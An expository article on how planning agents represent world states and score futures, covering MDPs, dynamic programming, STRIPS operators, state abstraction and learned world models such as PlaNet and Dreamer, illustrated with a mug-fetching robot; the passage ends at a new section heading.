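# How planning agents represent world states and score possible futures

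## How a planning agent turns predictions into a choice

A planning agent is a system that chooses its actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. A chess program that tries out moves in memory before it plays one is a planning agent, and so is a delivery robot that works out several routes and drives the cheapest. Such a system needs a description of its present situation, a way to predict how each action would change that situation, and a way to rank the results. Designers write some of these parts by hand and train others from data. The procedure that joins them is much the same everywhere, a loop of five steps:

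1. Observe. The agent reads its sensors or other inputs. What they deliver is an observation: a camera frame, a line of text, the position on a chessboard.
2. Form a state. From the observation, and often from memory of earlier ones, the agent builds a state, a description of the world at one moment that should suffice for predicting what follows each action.
3. Predict. For each action open to it, the agent works out which state would come next. It can then predict onward from the predicted state. A sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps ahead that it covers is the horizon.
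4. Score. An evaluation function gives each predicted state or sequence a number.
5. Act and repeat. The agent takes the action that leads to the best score, observes what happened, and starts again.

An agent that plans ten actions ahead doesn't have to carry out all ten before planning again. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes model predictive control, the standard engineering version of this loop, in which the controller plans over a limited horizon, executes only the first action, and then plans again with updated information. Predictions are rarely perfect, and replanning limits how long a bad one can affect the agent's actions.

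The idea predates the computers that now run it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries alternatives on the model because that is safer and takes less effort than trying them in reality. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies, as the tide does, so its output follows the height of the water. Craik also noted that a model must fail somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

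Within sixteen years people had turned this into programs. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a routine that generates the position each legal move would produce and picks the move whose result scores best. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described their General Problem Solver in the magazine *Computers and Automation*. The program treated a task as a set of objects and a set of operators that turn one object into another, and it searched for a sequence of operators that would turn the starting object into the desired one. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are moves. The program kept its general methods separate from the definitions of any one subject, so the same methods could work on symbolic logic or trigonometry.

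### Fetching a mug

A small problem shows the whole loop. A robot stands in a hall between a kitchen and an office, which are connected only through the hall. The robot can move to an adjoining room or grasp a mug in the same room, but it cannot put the mug down again. Each move or grasp costs 1. The goal is to be in the hall holding the mug. For now, the kitchen door is open, and the robot can see the mug on the kitchen counter.

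A state here needs two facts, the robot's room and the mug's place. With three rooms for the robot and three places for the mug (kitchen, office, gripper) that makes nine states. Three of them have the mug lying in the office, which cannot happen if it starts in the kitchen. The other six are these:

| State | Robot | Mug | What each action leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | hall | kitchen | go to kitchen: 2; go to office: 3 |
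| 2 | kitchen | kitchen | grasp: 4; go to hall: 1 |
| 3 | office | kitchen | go to hall: 1 |
| 4 | kitchen | gripper | go to hall: 5 |
| 5 (goal) | hall | gripper | stop |
| 6 | office | gripper | go to hall: 5 |

The robot can first go to the kitchen or the office, and neither action reaches the goal by itself. Expanding these options gives three sequences of two actions: kitchen then grasp, kitchen then back to the hall, and office then back to the hall. None of these reaches the goal either. Another expansion gives five sequences of three actions, and only one succeeds: go to the kitchen, grasp, go to the hall. Since every shorter sequence has failed, three actions is the minimum. The shortest plan that begins with the office takes five actions, because the robot has to come back and then do the same three. The first action "kitchen" therefore scores 3 and "office" scores 5, so the robot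 drives to the kitchen. There it looks again, and the same calculation gives two remaining actions.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the literature on planning agents writes problems of this kind as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, here the six rows of the table.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
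- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, a number the agent receives at each step. A cost is a negative reward.
- $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

The agent's task is to make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the chance of each next state depends on the present state and action alone, and the path by which the agent got there makes no further difference. That is a demand on the state description. If the robot's battery level affects whether a grasp works, the battery level has to be in the state.

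For the mug, every transition probability is 0 or 1, every action has reward −1, and $\gamma = 1$, so the best plan earns −3. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, represents a goal with a stopping state, in which no action has any effect and the reward is always zero. Reaching the goal can be modeled as a reward for entering that state.

$P$ represents chance. If the gripper slips one time in five, then $P(4 \mid 2, \text{grasp}) = 0.8$ and $P(2 \mid 2, \text{grasp}) = 0.2$. The robot needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ grasps on average, so the expected cost of fetching the mug rises from 3 to 3.25. The robot should still go to the kitchen first, but the fixed list "kitchen, grasp, hall" is no longer a good plan, because after a slip it sends the robot back to the hall with an empty gripper.

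The robot instead needs a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the rule "in the kitchen with the mug on the counter, grasp", the robot tries again if a grasp fails. The mathematician Richard Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, built his theory on this point. The classical approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare their returns, but ten actions over twenty steps already give $10^{20}$ sequences. Where decisions have random outcomes, Bellman judged the approach virtually impossible. He proposed finding a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state one is in, so that nobody has to know today what they will do at the tenth step.

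To find such a prescription he used what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. Write $f_N(p)$ for the best return obtainable from state $p$ with $N$ decisions left, and $T_k(p)$ for the state that decision $k$ produces. Then, for a process where chance plays no part and only the final state counts,

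$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p)).$$

One large problem becomes a chain of small ones. In the mug example, where the robot minimizes cost instead of maximizing return, the lowest remaining cost is 2 from the kitchen and 4 from the office. The lowest cost from the hall is therefore the smaller of $1 + 2$ and $1 + 4$, which is 3. The robot can choose by looking one step ahead, provided it already has the numbers 2 and 4. A few years later, Bellman (1957) studied a recurrence that arose from a practical problem about replacing industrial equipment. His paper, *A Markovian decision process*, is one of the early ones to use that name.

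All of this assumes the agent knows which state it is in. If the kitchen door were shut, the robot would have to plan over its beliefs about where the mug is, which is harder.

### Goal, score and prediction

Much of the confusion about planning agents comes from mixing up the goal, the prediction and the score. The goal is the outcome someone wants, which here is for the robot to be in the hall with the mug in its gripper. A prediction is a claim about what follows an action, regardless of whether anyone wants it. The score is the number the agent compares while planning.

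Shannon's chess program keeps the goal, the predictions and the score separate. The goal is checkmate, and the rules of chess give exact predictions. For the score, Shannon used a rough formula that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. It then subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. He needed a formula because the program cannot calculate to the end of the game. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves on each side, he estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ possible continuations.

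Such a score can be a poor measure of progress toward the goal. Halfway through an exchange of queens, the formula puts one side a queen ahead, even though that side is about to lose its lead on the next move. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in quiet positions and calculating exchanges move by move. How far an agent has to look ahead therefore depends on how good its score is. In the matchstick game Nim, a simple calculation on the pile sizes shows exactly whether a position is won or lost, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nobody knows such a simple, exact formula for chess.

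The robot can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose its designer removes the penalty of 1 per action and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with $\gamma = 1$. The goal and the predictions have not changed, but the three-action plan and the five-action plan now both score 1, and so does a plan that wanders between the rooms for an hour before reaching the goal. Setting $\gamma = 0.9$ favors shorter plans again, because the reward then counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if it arrives with the third action and about 0.66 with the fifth.

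A robot with the right goal and a sensible score will still drive to the office if it wrongly predicts that it can grasp the mug there. Adjusting the score won't correct the prediction, so anyone trying to explain an agent's foolish choice has to check whether the goal, the score or the prediction was wrong.

Evaluation functions come in two main kinds. A heuristic estimates the remaining cost from a state to a stated goal. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy. An agent can use either one to score the part of the future beyond the horizon.

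### Acting without lookahead

The robot could also fetch the mug without planning. A person could steer it through the task a few hundred times, and a learning program could then fit a policy to the recordings. Zhu describes the usual method, behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy's parameters to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Under the trained policy, the robot goes to the kitchen when the mug is there, grasps it when it can, and returns to the hall. This also has a cost of 3, but the robot makes no predictions.

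A planning agent and a cloned policy respond differently to change. A cloned policy learns from the situations the demonstrator got into, but its own small errors take it into others, where it errs more. Zhu adds that this training has no explicit mechanism for improving on the demonstrations. If the person always looked into the office first, the robot would do so too, at a cost of 5, while a planning agent with the same table of moves would find the plan that costs 3. If the goal changes so that the mug has to end up in the office, the planning agent keeps all its predictions, tests for a different final state, and finds a plan of four actions, while the cloned policy stops in the hall. A policy that takes the task as one of its inputs may cope if its training covered similar tasks.

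These weaknesses come from copying, and not every policy without lookahead has all of them. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy or a value function by trial and error, using a reward and no explicit predictive model, and it can become better than any demonstrator.

A planning agent has to repeat its computation at every decision. Shannon considered the opposite extreme for chess, a "dictionary" in which the machine would simply look up the correct move for any position. It would need roughly $10^{43}$ entries. A trained policy network is in effect a compressed, imperfect version of this dictionary that takes a lot of computation to train but little to use.

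Many systems fall in between. A designer can use a predictive model to generate simulated experience, train a policy on it, and then let the policy act without lookahead. A system can therefore have a model without using it to plan at the moment of choice. Zhu remarks that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do well without internal models.

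### What "world model" means

An agent makes its predictions with a world model, a term that now has several other uses. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI and sorts world models by their output. Renderers output pixels for people to look at. A video generator, for example, may produce a city that looks flawless from the air but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that another program can compute on. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions.

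The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), fits these roles into the decision loop. The simulator approximates the transition probabilities, the renderer approximates the mapping from state to observation, and the planner chooses an action. The team objects that the scheme classifies outputs, when a single internal representation might produce all of them. It would reserve the term "world model" for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how that state changes, and generate testable predictions. Zhu's definition is broader. It covers anything a system has learned about how its environment is built, what condition it is in or how it changes, as long as this helps the system to understand, predict or decide.

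The disagreement over the term "world model" is only partly about wording. The claim that a robot "has a world model" might mean that it can draw a convincing kitchen, or that it can predict that the counter will be empty after it grasps the mug. Only the second ability helps the robot choose an action.

Here *world model* means anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Unlike Zhu's definition, this one includes models that nobody trained, such as the rules of chess typed in by a programmer, or the six-row table above, which is a complete world model of the mug problem. It also requires the prediction to depend on what the agent does. GraphCast, a weather forecaster that the Shanghai team classes as a scientific simulator, is not a world model in this sense because it takes no action as input. A video generator that responds to steering commands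 is one, even if its physics is poor, but a generator that only continues a clip is not. A planner in World Labs' sense is closer to a whole agent, and may or may not contain a world model.

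## What a state representation has to keep

A world model's predictions can use only what the current state contains. Suppose the mug robot's state recorded only which room the robot was in. The state would then be "hall" both at the start, with three actions still to go, and at the finish, when the robot has the mug and should stop. A robot that plans from the state alone could not tell these situations apart, although remembering the grasp would be enough to distinguish them.

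A state is good enough when this cannot happen, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve any prediction that matters. Write $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$ for everything the agent has observed and done up to time $t$, and $z_t = \phi(h_t)$ for the state that some rule $\phi$ builds from it. Let $y$ be whatever the agent needs to predict. The state is *sufficient* for $y$ if, for every history and every action $a$,

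$$P(y \mid z_t, a) = P(y \mid h_t, a).$$

When $y$ is the next state together with the reward, this is the Markov property that every MDP assumes.

The complete history passes this test trivially, and so does a state that also counts how often the robot has crossed the hall. Sufficiency therefore doesn't determine what a designer should leave out. Whether a state is sufficient also depends on $y$. The state can omit the mug's color if $y$ is the cost of fetching the mug, but not if $y$ is the next camera image.

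### Facts instead of state numbers

The six-row table for the mug problem is a *flat* representation, which gives each state a number and lists what every action does to that state. Driving from the hall to the kitchen moves the robot the same way wherever the mug is, but a flat table needs a separate row for each place the mug could be. If the designer adds ten independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a light is on, the nine combinations of robot and mug positions become $9 \times 2^{10} = 9{,}216$ states.

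A *factored* representation describes a state as a collection of separate facts. The classic version comes from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which describes a planner built for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson thought a simple matrix or list was usually adequate for puzzles and games, but a robot had to reason about many facts about rooms, doors and objects. They called each set of facts a "world model", a term that elsewhere in these sections means the predictor. An operator describes each action with a precondition that must be true beforehand, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true.

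The mug problem needs two operators, where $x$, $y$ and $m$ are blanks to fill with particular rooms and objects:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| go($x$, $y$) | at(robot, $x$), connects($x$, $y$) | at(robot, $x$) | at(robot, $y$) |
| grasp($m$, $x$) | at(robot, $x$), in($m$, $x$) | in($m$, $x$) | holding($m$) |

Four facts never change: connects(hall, kitchen), connects(kitchen, hall), connects(hall, office) and connects(office, hall). The start adds at(robot, hall) and in(mug, kitchen). The goal is at(robot, hall) together with holding(mug). The plan then runs as follows:

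1. go(hall, kitchen) deletes at(robot, hall) and adds at(robot, kitchen).
2. grasp(mug, kitchen) deletes in(mug, kitchen) and adds holding(mug).
3. go(kitchen, hall) deletes at(robot, kitchen) and adds at(robot, hall), and both goal facts are now true.

The operators are this short partly because of which facts the encoding records. The operator "go" doesn't have to mention the mug because holding(mug) stays true in every room. If the encoding also recorded the mug's room while the robot carried it, every move would have to update that too. Fikes and Nilsson had a similar problem with facts that follow from other facts. "Box 1 is next to box 2" follows from the positions of the boxes, and may become false when either box moves. They made operators delete only basic facts, such as positions, and attached to each derived fact a list of the basic facts it depended on, so that the program could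 check whether those still held.

Planning researchers later standardized such encodings in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which contains the predicates and operators (here "go" and "grasp"), and a problem, which contains the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Adding a second mug or a new destination requires editing only the problem. Later versions can also express quantities such as fuel, actions that take time, and effects that occur with some probability.

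### What an action leaves alone

With a factored state, a planner also has to work out which properties an action leaves unchanged. The statement "the robot drove to the kitchen" doesn't logically imply that the mug is still on the counter. A planner that works by proof alone needs another statement, called a frame axiom, that driving does not move mugs. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a domain with $M$ actions and $N$ properties generally needs almost $MN$ frame axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

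The mug problem has six actions (four drives and two grasps) and six facts that can change, which makes 36 pairs of action and fact. Each action changes two facts, so there are 12 effects to state and 24 non-effects, each of which needs a frame axiom. Adding 20 facts about furniture that no action changes would require another 120 frame axioms.

In STRIPS, any fact that an operator does not delete stays as it was, so an operator doesn't have to list the furniture it leaves in place. Fikes and Nilsson used the same assumption to save memory, storing each imagined state as a short list of facts added to the initial state and another of facts deleted from it. They compared STRIPS with an earlier planner by Cordell Green that relied on theorem proving throughout. STRIPS found a four-action plan for pushing three boxes together. Green's program had not solved that version, though it had solved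 a simpler one that took two actions. The comparison was small and made by STRIPS's own developers. STRIPS also searched differently, so the assumption about unchanged facts may not explain all of the improvement.

According to teaching slides from Michigan Tech, the frame problem is no longer significant under this convention. That seems fair with regard to the work of writing axioms, but the convention can still produce false predictions. If the kitchen door swings shut behind the robot and no operator mentions the door, the robot will assume the door is still open and plan to leave through it.

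Separate facts also let a program work out which of them a particular plan relies on. For the mug, one can reason backward from the goal:

- Before the last drive, the robot must be in the kitchen and holding the mug, and the kitchen must connect to the hall.
- Before the grasp, the mug must be in the kitchen instead of the gripper.
- Before the first drive, the robot must be in the hall, and the connection from hall to kitchen must exist as well.

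Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored such conditions in a table alongside each plan. During execution, a supervising program called PLANEX used the table to decide which part of the plan could run next. If another box was already where the robot had meant to push one, PLANEX could use that box and continue. The mug's color and the furniture appear in none of the lists above, so this plan does not depend on them.

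### Objects and learned vectors

All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen which facts to represent. A robot with a camera receives pixels, and in many current systems a neural network turns them into a latent state, a learned vector or code that represents the state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, lists several forms, including continuous vectors, discrete tokens, three-dimensional occupancy maps and object-centric states.

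An object-centric state has a separate vector for each object, $z_t = (z_t^1, \dots, z_t^n)$. The model computes an object's next vector from its current vector, the vectors of the objects it interacts with, and the action. A rule learned for one mug can apply to another. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, judges the evidence for such states strongest in tasks like manipulation, where the world consists of separate objects. The evidence is weaker for fluids, deformable objects and cluttered scenes, where a network may fail to find the right objects. A single vector for the whole state avoids the need to find objects, but is harder to inspect, search over or change one piece at a time.

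| Representation | The mug problem in this form | Makes easy | Makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | "state 4" | looking up the exact result of an action | predicting from a state outside the table |
| Symbolic facts | at(robot, kitchen), holding(mug) | actions that change a few facts; seeing what the goal still lacks | anything nobody named, such as how firm the grip is |
| Object-based | one vector for the robot, one for the mug | contact between objects; adding another mug | spilled coffee |
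| Single learned vector | a few hundred numbers computed from images | visual regularities that nobody named | asking what changes if only the mug moves |

### Merging states

A designer or a learning program may be able to shrink any state representation by treating several states as one, which is usually called state abstraction. A function $\phi$ assigns every state to a class, and the agent plans over the classes.

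The strictest of the standard rules is *bisimulation*. It allows states $s_1$ and $s_2$ into the same class only if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

A bisimulation merges two states only if they give equal rewards and have equal chances of reaching each class of merged states. They need not lead to the same individual state. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) describes bisimulations as abstractions that preserve the Markov property, so the classes form a smaller decision process in which the agent can plan as before.

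If the mug may be red or blue, the nine states become eighteen, and each red state pairs with a blue state that matches it in everything else. Every action has cost 1 in both states of a pair and the same probability of leading to each next pair, so both conditions hold and the state can leave out the color. If the blue glaze were slippery, so that a grasp worked with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the second condition would fail at the counter and the state would have to keep the color, or at least the slipperiness.

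A less obvious merger can combine the two states in which the robot holds the mug in the kitchen or the office. From either room, its only useful move is to return to the hall, which finishes the task at a cost of 1. The two states therefore meet both conditions, and merging them leaves eight of the original nine.

### Which mergers are safe to plan with

Bisimulation preserves more than an agent needs to choose its next action. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) collected other researchers' looser rules and arranged them in a hierarchy of five types. Their later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restates the results.

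Most of the hierarchy depends on action values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent acts optimally afterward. Measured as cost instead of return, with the robot in the hall and the mug in the kitchen, $Q^*$ is 3 for "go to kitchen" and 5 for "go to office". The table shows the result of applying each rule to the nine mug states and merging as many states as the rule permits.

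| What merged states must share | Symbol | Mug states left | Is the best plan over classes always best in the original problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each class (bisimulation) | $\phi_{model}$ | 8 | yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | 8 | yes |
| The value of every action under optimal behavior | $\phi_{Q^*}$ | 6 | yes |
| The best action and its value | $\phi_{a^*}$ | 6 | yes |
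| The best action only | $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | 5 | no |

Two of the classes in the six-state version are "in the same room as the mug" and "in a side room without the mug", regardless of which room that is. This version is not a bisimulation, because if the robot starts in a side room without the mug and drives to the hall, the merged model cannot predict whether the mug will be in the kitchen or the office. The optimal cost from the hall is 3 in both cases, so the ambiguity doesn't harm the plan.

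Merging states by best action alone goes wrong. In four of the nine states the best action is "go to hall": the two in which the robot holds the mug in a side room, and the two in which it is in one side room and the mug is in the other. If the merged model weighs these four equally, it predicts that a robot in this class has a one-in-two chance of returning to the hall with the mug. When the robot is in the hall and the mug is in the kitchen, going to the office puts the robot in this class after one action, at a predicted total cost of 4. Going to the kitchen and grasping the mug takes two actions to reach the class, for a total of 5. The planner therefore sends the robot to the office, and when it returns without the mug, sends it there again. This happens because the planner uses values that the merger has mixed together. The five classes are enough to write down the best policy, and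 Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work.

None of the five rules merges states by value alone, and the mug shows why. With an empty-handed robot in the hall, "mug in kitchen" and "mug in office" both have an optimal cost of 3, but they need different first moves. Merge them with equal weight and the model predicts that either side room has the mug half the time. Let $V$ be the predicted cost from the hall. One drive costs 1, success leaves 2 more, and failure leaves 1 for the return plus another $V$:

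$$V = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + V), \qquad\text{so } V = 5.$$

Both moves get the same score. A robot that always breaks the tie by choosing the kitchen fetches the mug in three actions if the mug is there. If the mug is in the office, the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever.

Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how the remaining rules differ. The state includes position coordinates $X$ and $Y$, plus a color and a counter that can each take $d$ values. One action advances the counter for a fixed penalty, and another advances the color for a penalty that depends on the current color. Neither helps the agent reach the goal. An abstraction that keeps every action's optimal value must retain the color, because the color determines the penalty for changing it. An abstraction that keeps only the best action and its value can drop both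 the color and the counter. For $d = 10$, the 100 combinations of color and counter shrink to 10 under the first rule and to 1 under the second. Keeping only the best action, without its value, also removes $Y$, and planning then produces a worse policy.

Merging states by their optimal values requires knowing those values, and finding them means solving the problem that the merging was supposed to simplify. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several sample problems, then keeping the variables that matter in at least one of them when solving a larger problem of the same family. This can miss a variable if there are few samples or the new problem is unusual. Bisimulation needs only the model, but it usually merges fewer states.

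Exact equality is also rare outside toy examples. If grasps fail 20 percent of the time with a red mug and 21 percent with a blue one, an agent using bisimulation can't ignore the color, even though the expected number of grasps changes only from 1.25 to about 1.27 and the best policy stays the same. Approximate abstractions merge states whose rewards and transitions, or optimal action values, differ by less than a chosen tolerance. This makes the problem smaller, with a small loss in performance.

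### Sufficient for what?

The hierarchy concerns one use of a state, choosing actions for a fixed reward. Kim also considers learned states and other uses, and argues that a latent state isn't better merely because it preserves more. The table lists four of the uses Kim distinguishes and illustrates them with the mug.

| Use | Must keep | Can drop | With the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | structure that shapes future observations | pixel-level noise | keep the color, drop the camera's grain |
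| Control | values and the consequences of actions | detail irrelevant to reward | keep the mug's place, drop the color |
| Memory | hidden facts from earlier observations | stale or irrelevant context | keep where the mug was before the door closed |
| Counterfactuals | factors that an intervention would change | correlations seen while only watching | keep what makes a grasp succeed |

An exact belief state, a probability distribution over possible states of the world, is enough for both prediction and control if the agent also knows the transition, observation and reward models. Learned systems only approximate this, and their approximations favor one use over the other.

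A state representation can support accurate prediction without supporting good control, and vice versa. Suppose a robot can fetch either of two identical mugs, but one belongs to a visitor who will be annoyed if the robot takes it. A state could be enough to predict every future camera image perfectly and still omit the mug's owner, on whom the reward depends. A state that omits color can be enough to fetch the right mug every time, but not to predict the images. Kim therefore wants researchers to test representation quality and planning quality separately. Value-equivalent models are designed to learn only the consequences that matter for estimating value, not to predict images.

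Kim's point about counterfactuals concerns data, because watching alone cannot show what the robot's own actions cause. Suppose that in all the recordings, a colleague puts the mug on the counter whenever the robot sets off for the kitchen. A model could fit every recording by learning that the mug ends up on the counter after the robot drives to the kitchen, but it would be wrong when the colleague is away. The agent needs data from varied actions or some assumption about cause and effect.

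The three propositions behind this part of Kim's paper restate established results, and the paper is a conceptual review with no new experiments. It rates existing systems on what their developers designed them to do, not how well they do it. The paper therefore leaves open whether purely predictive states fall short in practice. Kim proposes testing this by training predictive and control-oriented representations with matched computation, adapting them equally, and comparing them on control tasks. If the predictive ones do as well without further changes to the representation, predictive sufficiency is enough in that setting.

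Kim also orders learned states from faithful reconstruction of observations to task-relevant compression, placing causal models at the compressed end, beyond value-equivalent ones. That ordering is debatable, because a causal model may need to keep more than a value-equivalent one does. For example, a state used to answer "what if someone closed the door?" has to represent the door even when no current reward depends on it.

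### The price of a small state

Merging two states can be safe for one goal but not for the next. Suppose the robot must now end in the office with the mug. "Kitchen, mug in gripper" is two moves from the new goal and "office, mug in gripper" has already reached it, yet even the conservative eight-state bisimulation merged them. Bisimulation depends on the reward, and the new goal changes the reward. Kim similarly points out that learned states shaped by value are specific to a reward and may not retain what a new task requires.

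If a goal is any non-empty set of acceptable final states, going from nine states to six classes reduces the number of goals that can be expressed from $2^9 - 1 = 511$ to at most $2^6 - 1 = 63$. Neither description can express "bring the red mug", because both leave out color. Restoring the color doubles the number of states, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles it again. Six states are enough if the designer is certain that the robot will only ever bring this mug to the hall, but a designer who expects other errands needs a larger description before knowing which parts of it the robot will use.

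## Learned models that predict the next state

When developers train a world model from data, they specify what a state should keep indirectly, through the loss, which is the number that training reduces. A neural network reliably keeps a fact only if dropping it would raise the loss, so what the state keeps depends heavily on what the network has to predict.

Most learned models predict one of three targets: the next observation, the latent state that an encoder computes from the next observation, or only the rewards, values and actions that a planner will need. In each case, an encoder turns an observation $o_t$ into a latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the action $a_t$.

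### Rebuilding the observation

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images. Its world model is a *recurrent state-space model*, whose latent state has two parts. A deterministic part $h_t$ carries memory forward, and a random part $z_t$ holds whatever could have turned out differently. Each time step of training has four operations:

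1. Update the memory from the last state and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. Predict the random part from memory alone, before using the new image. The result is a probability distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
3. Correct the prediction with the image. The encoder outputs a second distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, and the model draws $z_t$ from it.
4. Rebuild the image $o_t$ and the reward $r_t$ from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

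The loss adds up the errors of steps 2 and 4:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

The first two terms are small when the rebuilt image and reward are close to the real ones. PlaNet's image term reduces to squared error per pixel. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction in step 2 is from the corrected distribution in step 3.

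Suppose the mug robot's gripper slips one time in five, and $z_t$ records only whether the grasp worked, which is obvious from the image. If the model predicts success with probability 0.8, the KL term is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ after a success and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ after a slip, or 0.50 on average. If it overconfidently predicts success with probability 0.99, the terms are 0.01 and 4.61, or 0.93 on average. The average KL term is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one.

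In experiments, PlaNet needed both the deterministic and random parts of its state. The random part lets the model represent several possible futures, and the deterministic part helps it retain information over many steps.

After training, the agent can repeat steps 1 and 2 without images, so rollouts take little compute. PlaNet tries thousands of action sequences this way, adds up the predicted rewards for each, executes the first action of its plan and plans again. On simulated control tasks it did better than A3C, a model-free method, with about 200 times less interaction on average.

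The later Dreamer agents instead use the same kind of model to train a policy and a value function on simulated rollouts, and the policy then acts without lookahead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It splits the KL term into two copies. One, with weight 1, trains the predictor to match the encoder, and the other, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce output that is easier to predict. Training doesn't reduce either copy further once it falls below 1 nat (the unit of the calculation above), because otherwise it could settle on states that are easy to predict but contain little information about the input.

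DreamerV3 ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The best-known task is set in the video game Minecraft, where an agent has to find or make twelve items in sequence, ending with a diamond, in a newly generated world each time. Every agent the team trained on this task found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. However, the team used a block-breaking setting from earlier work, because a policy that samples its actions would struggle to hold a key down long enough to break a block.

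In the same paper, Hafner and colleagues tested on 14 tasks how much reconstruction matters. They stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Every image gives the network something to learn from, whereas a reward may arrive only once in thousands of steps.

### Dreamer 4 and the limits of pixels

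*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and is trained in stages. First, an encoder and decoder learn to compress video frames and rebuild them. The developers then freeze the encoder and train a predictor on its latent states. They mix the next latent state with random noise, and the predictor learns to recover the clean state from the noisy version, the earlier states and the actions. After training, it generates each new frame from pure noise in four passes.

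In the main experiment, Dreamer 4 had no contact with the game during training. It learned a world model using only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then improved its policy inside that model. Over 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent, about seven episodes. A cloned policy that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11 percent. The diamond rate is low, given that an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find one, but no earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recordings alone.

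Most of the recordings didn't need action labels. A model trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours predicted 85 percent as accurately as one trained with actions for all of them, according to one image measure, and just as accurately according to another. This matters for robots because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely includes a record of motor commands.

A reconstruction loss does not directly measure how useful a model is for planning. Suppose a mug covers 16 pixels of a 64-by-64 gray image, with brightness from 0 to 1. If one model leaves the mug on the counter after a grasp, and those 16 pixels are each wrong by 0.5, its total squared error is $16 \times 0.25 = 4$. If another model predicts the mug correctly but makes the other 4,080 pixels too bright by 0.05, its error is $4{,}080 \times 0.0025 = 10.2$. The second model has the higher loss, even though it is the only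 one of the two that could be used for planning.

A model trained to reconstruct images tends to discard small details, even important ones, while using capacity on large textures that no goal depends on. It can serve many new goals, such as "bring the red mug", if the relevant fact is visible and large enough, but not goals that depend on something no image shows, such as who owns the mug. Dreamer 4 also has a context of only 9.6 seconds, so an object out of view for longer may look different when it reappears.

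### Predicting the next embedding

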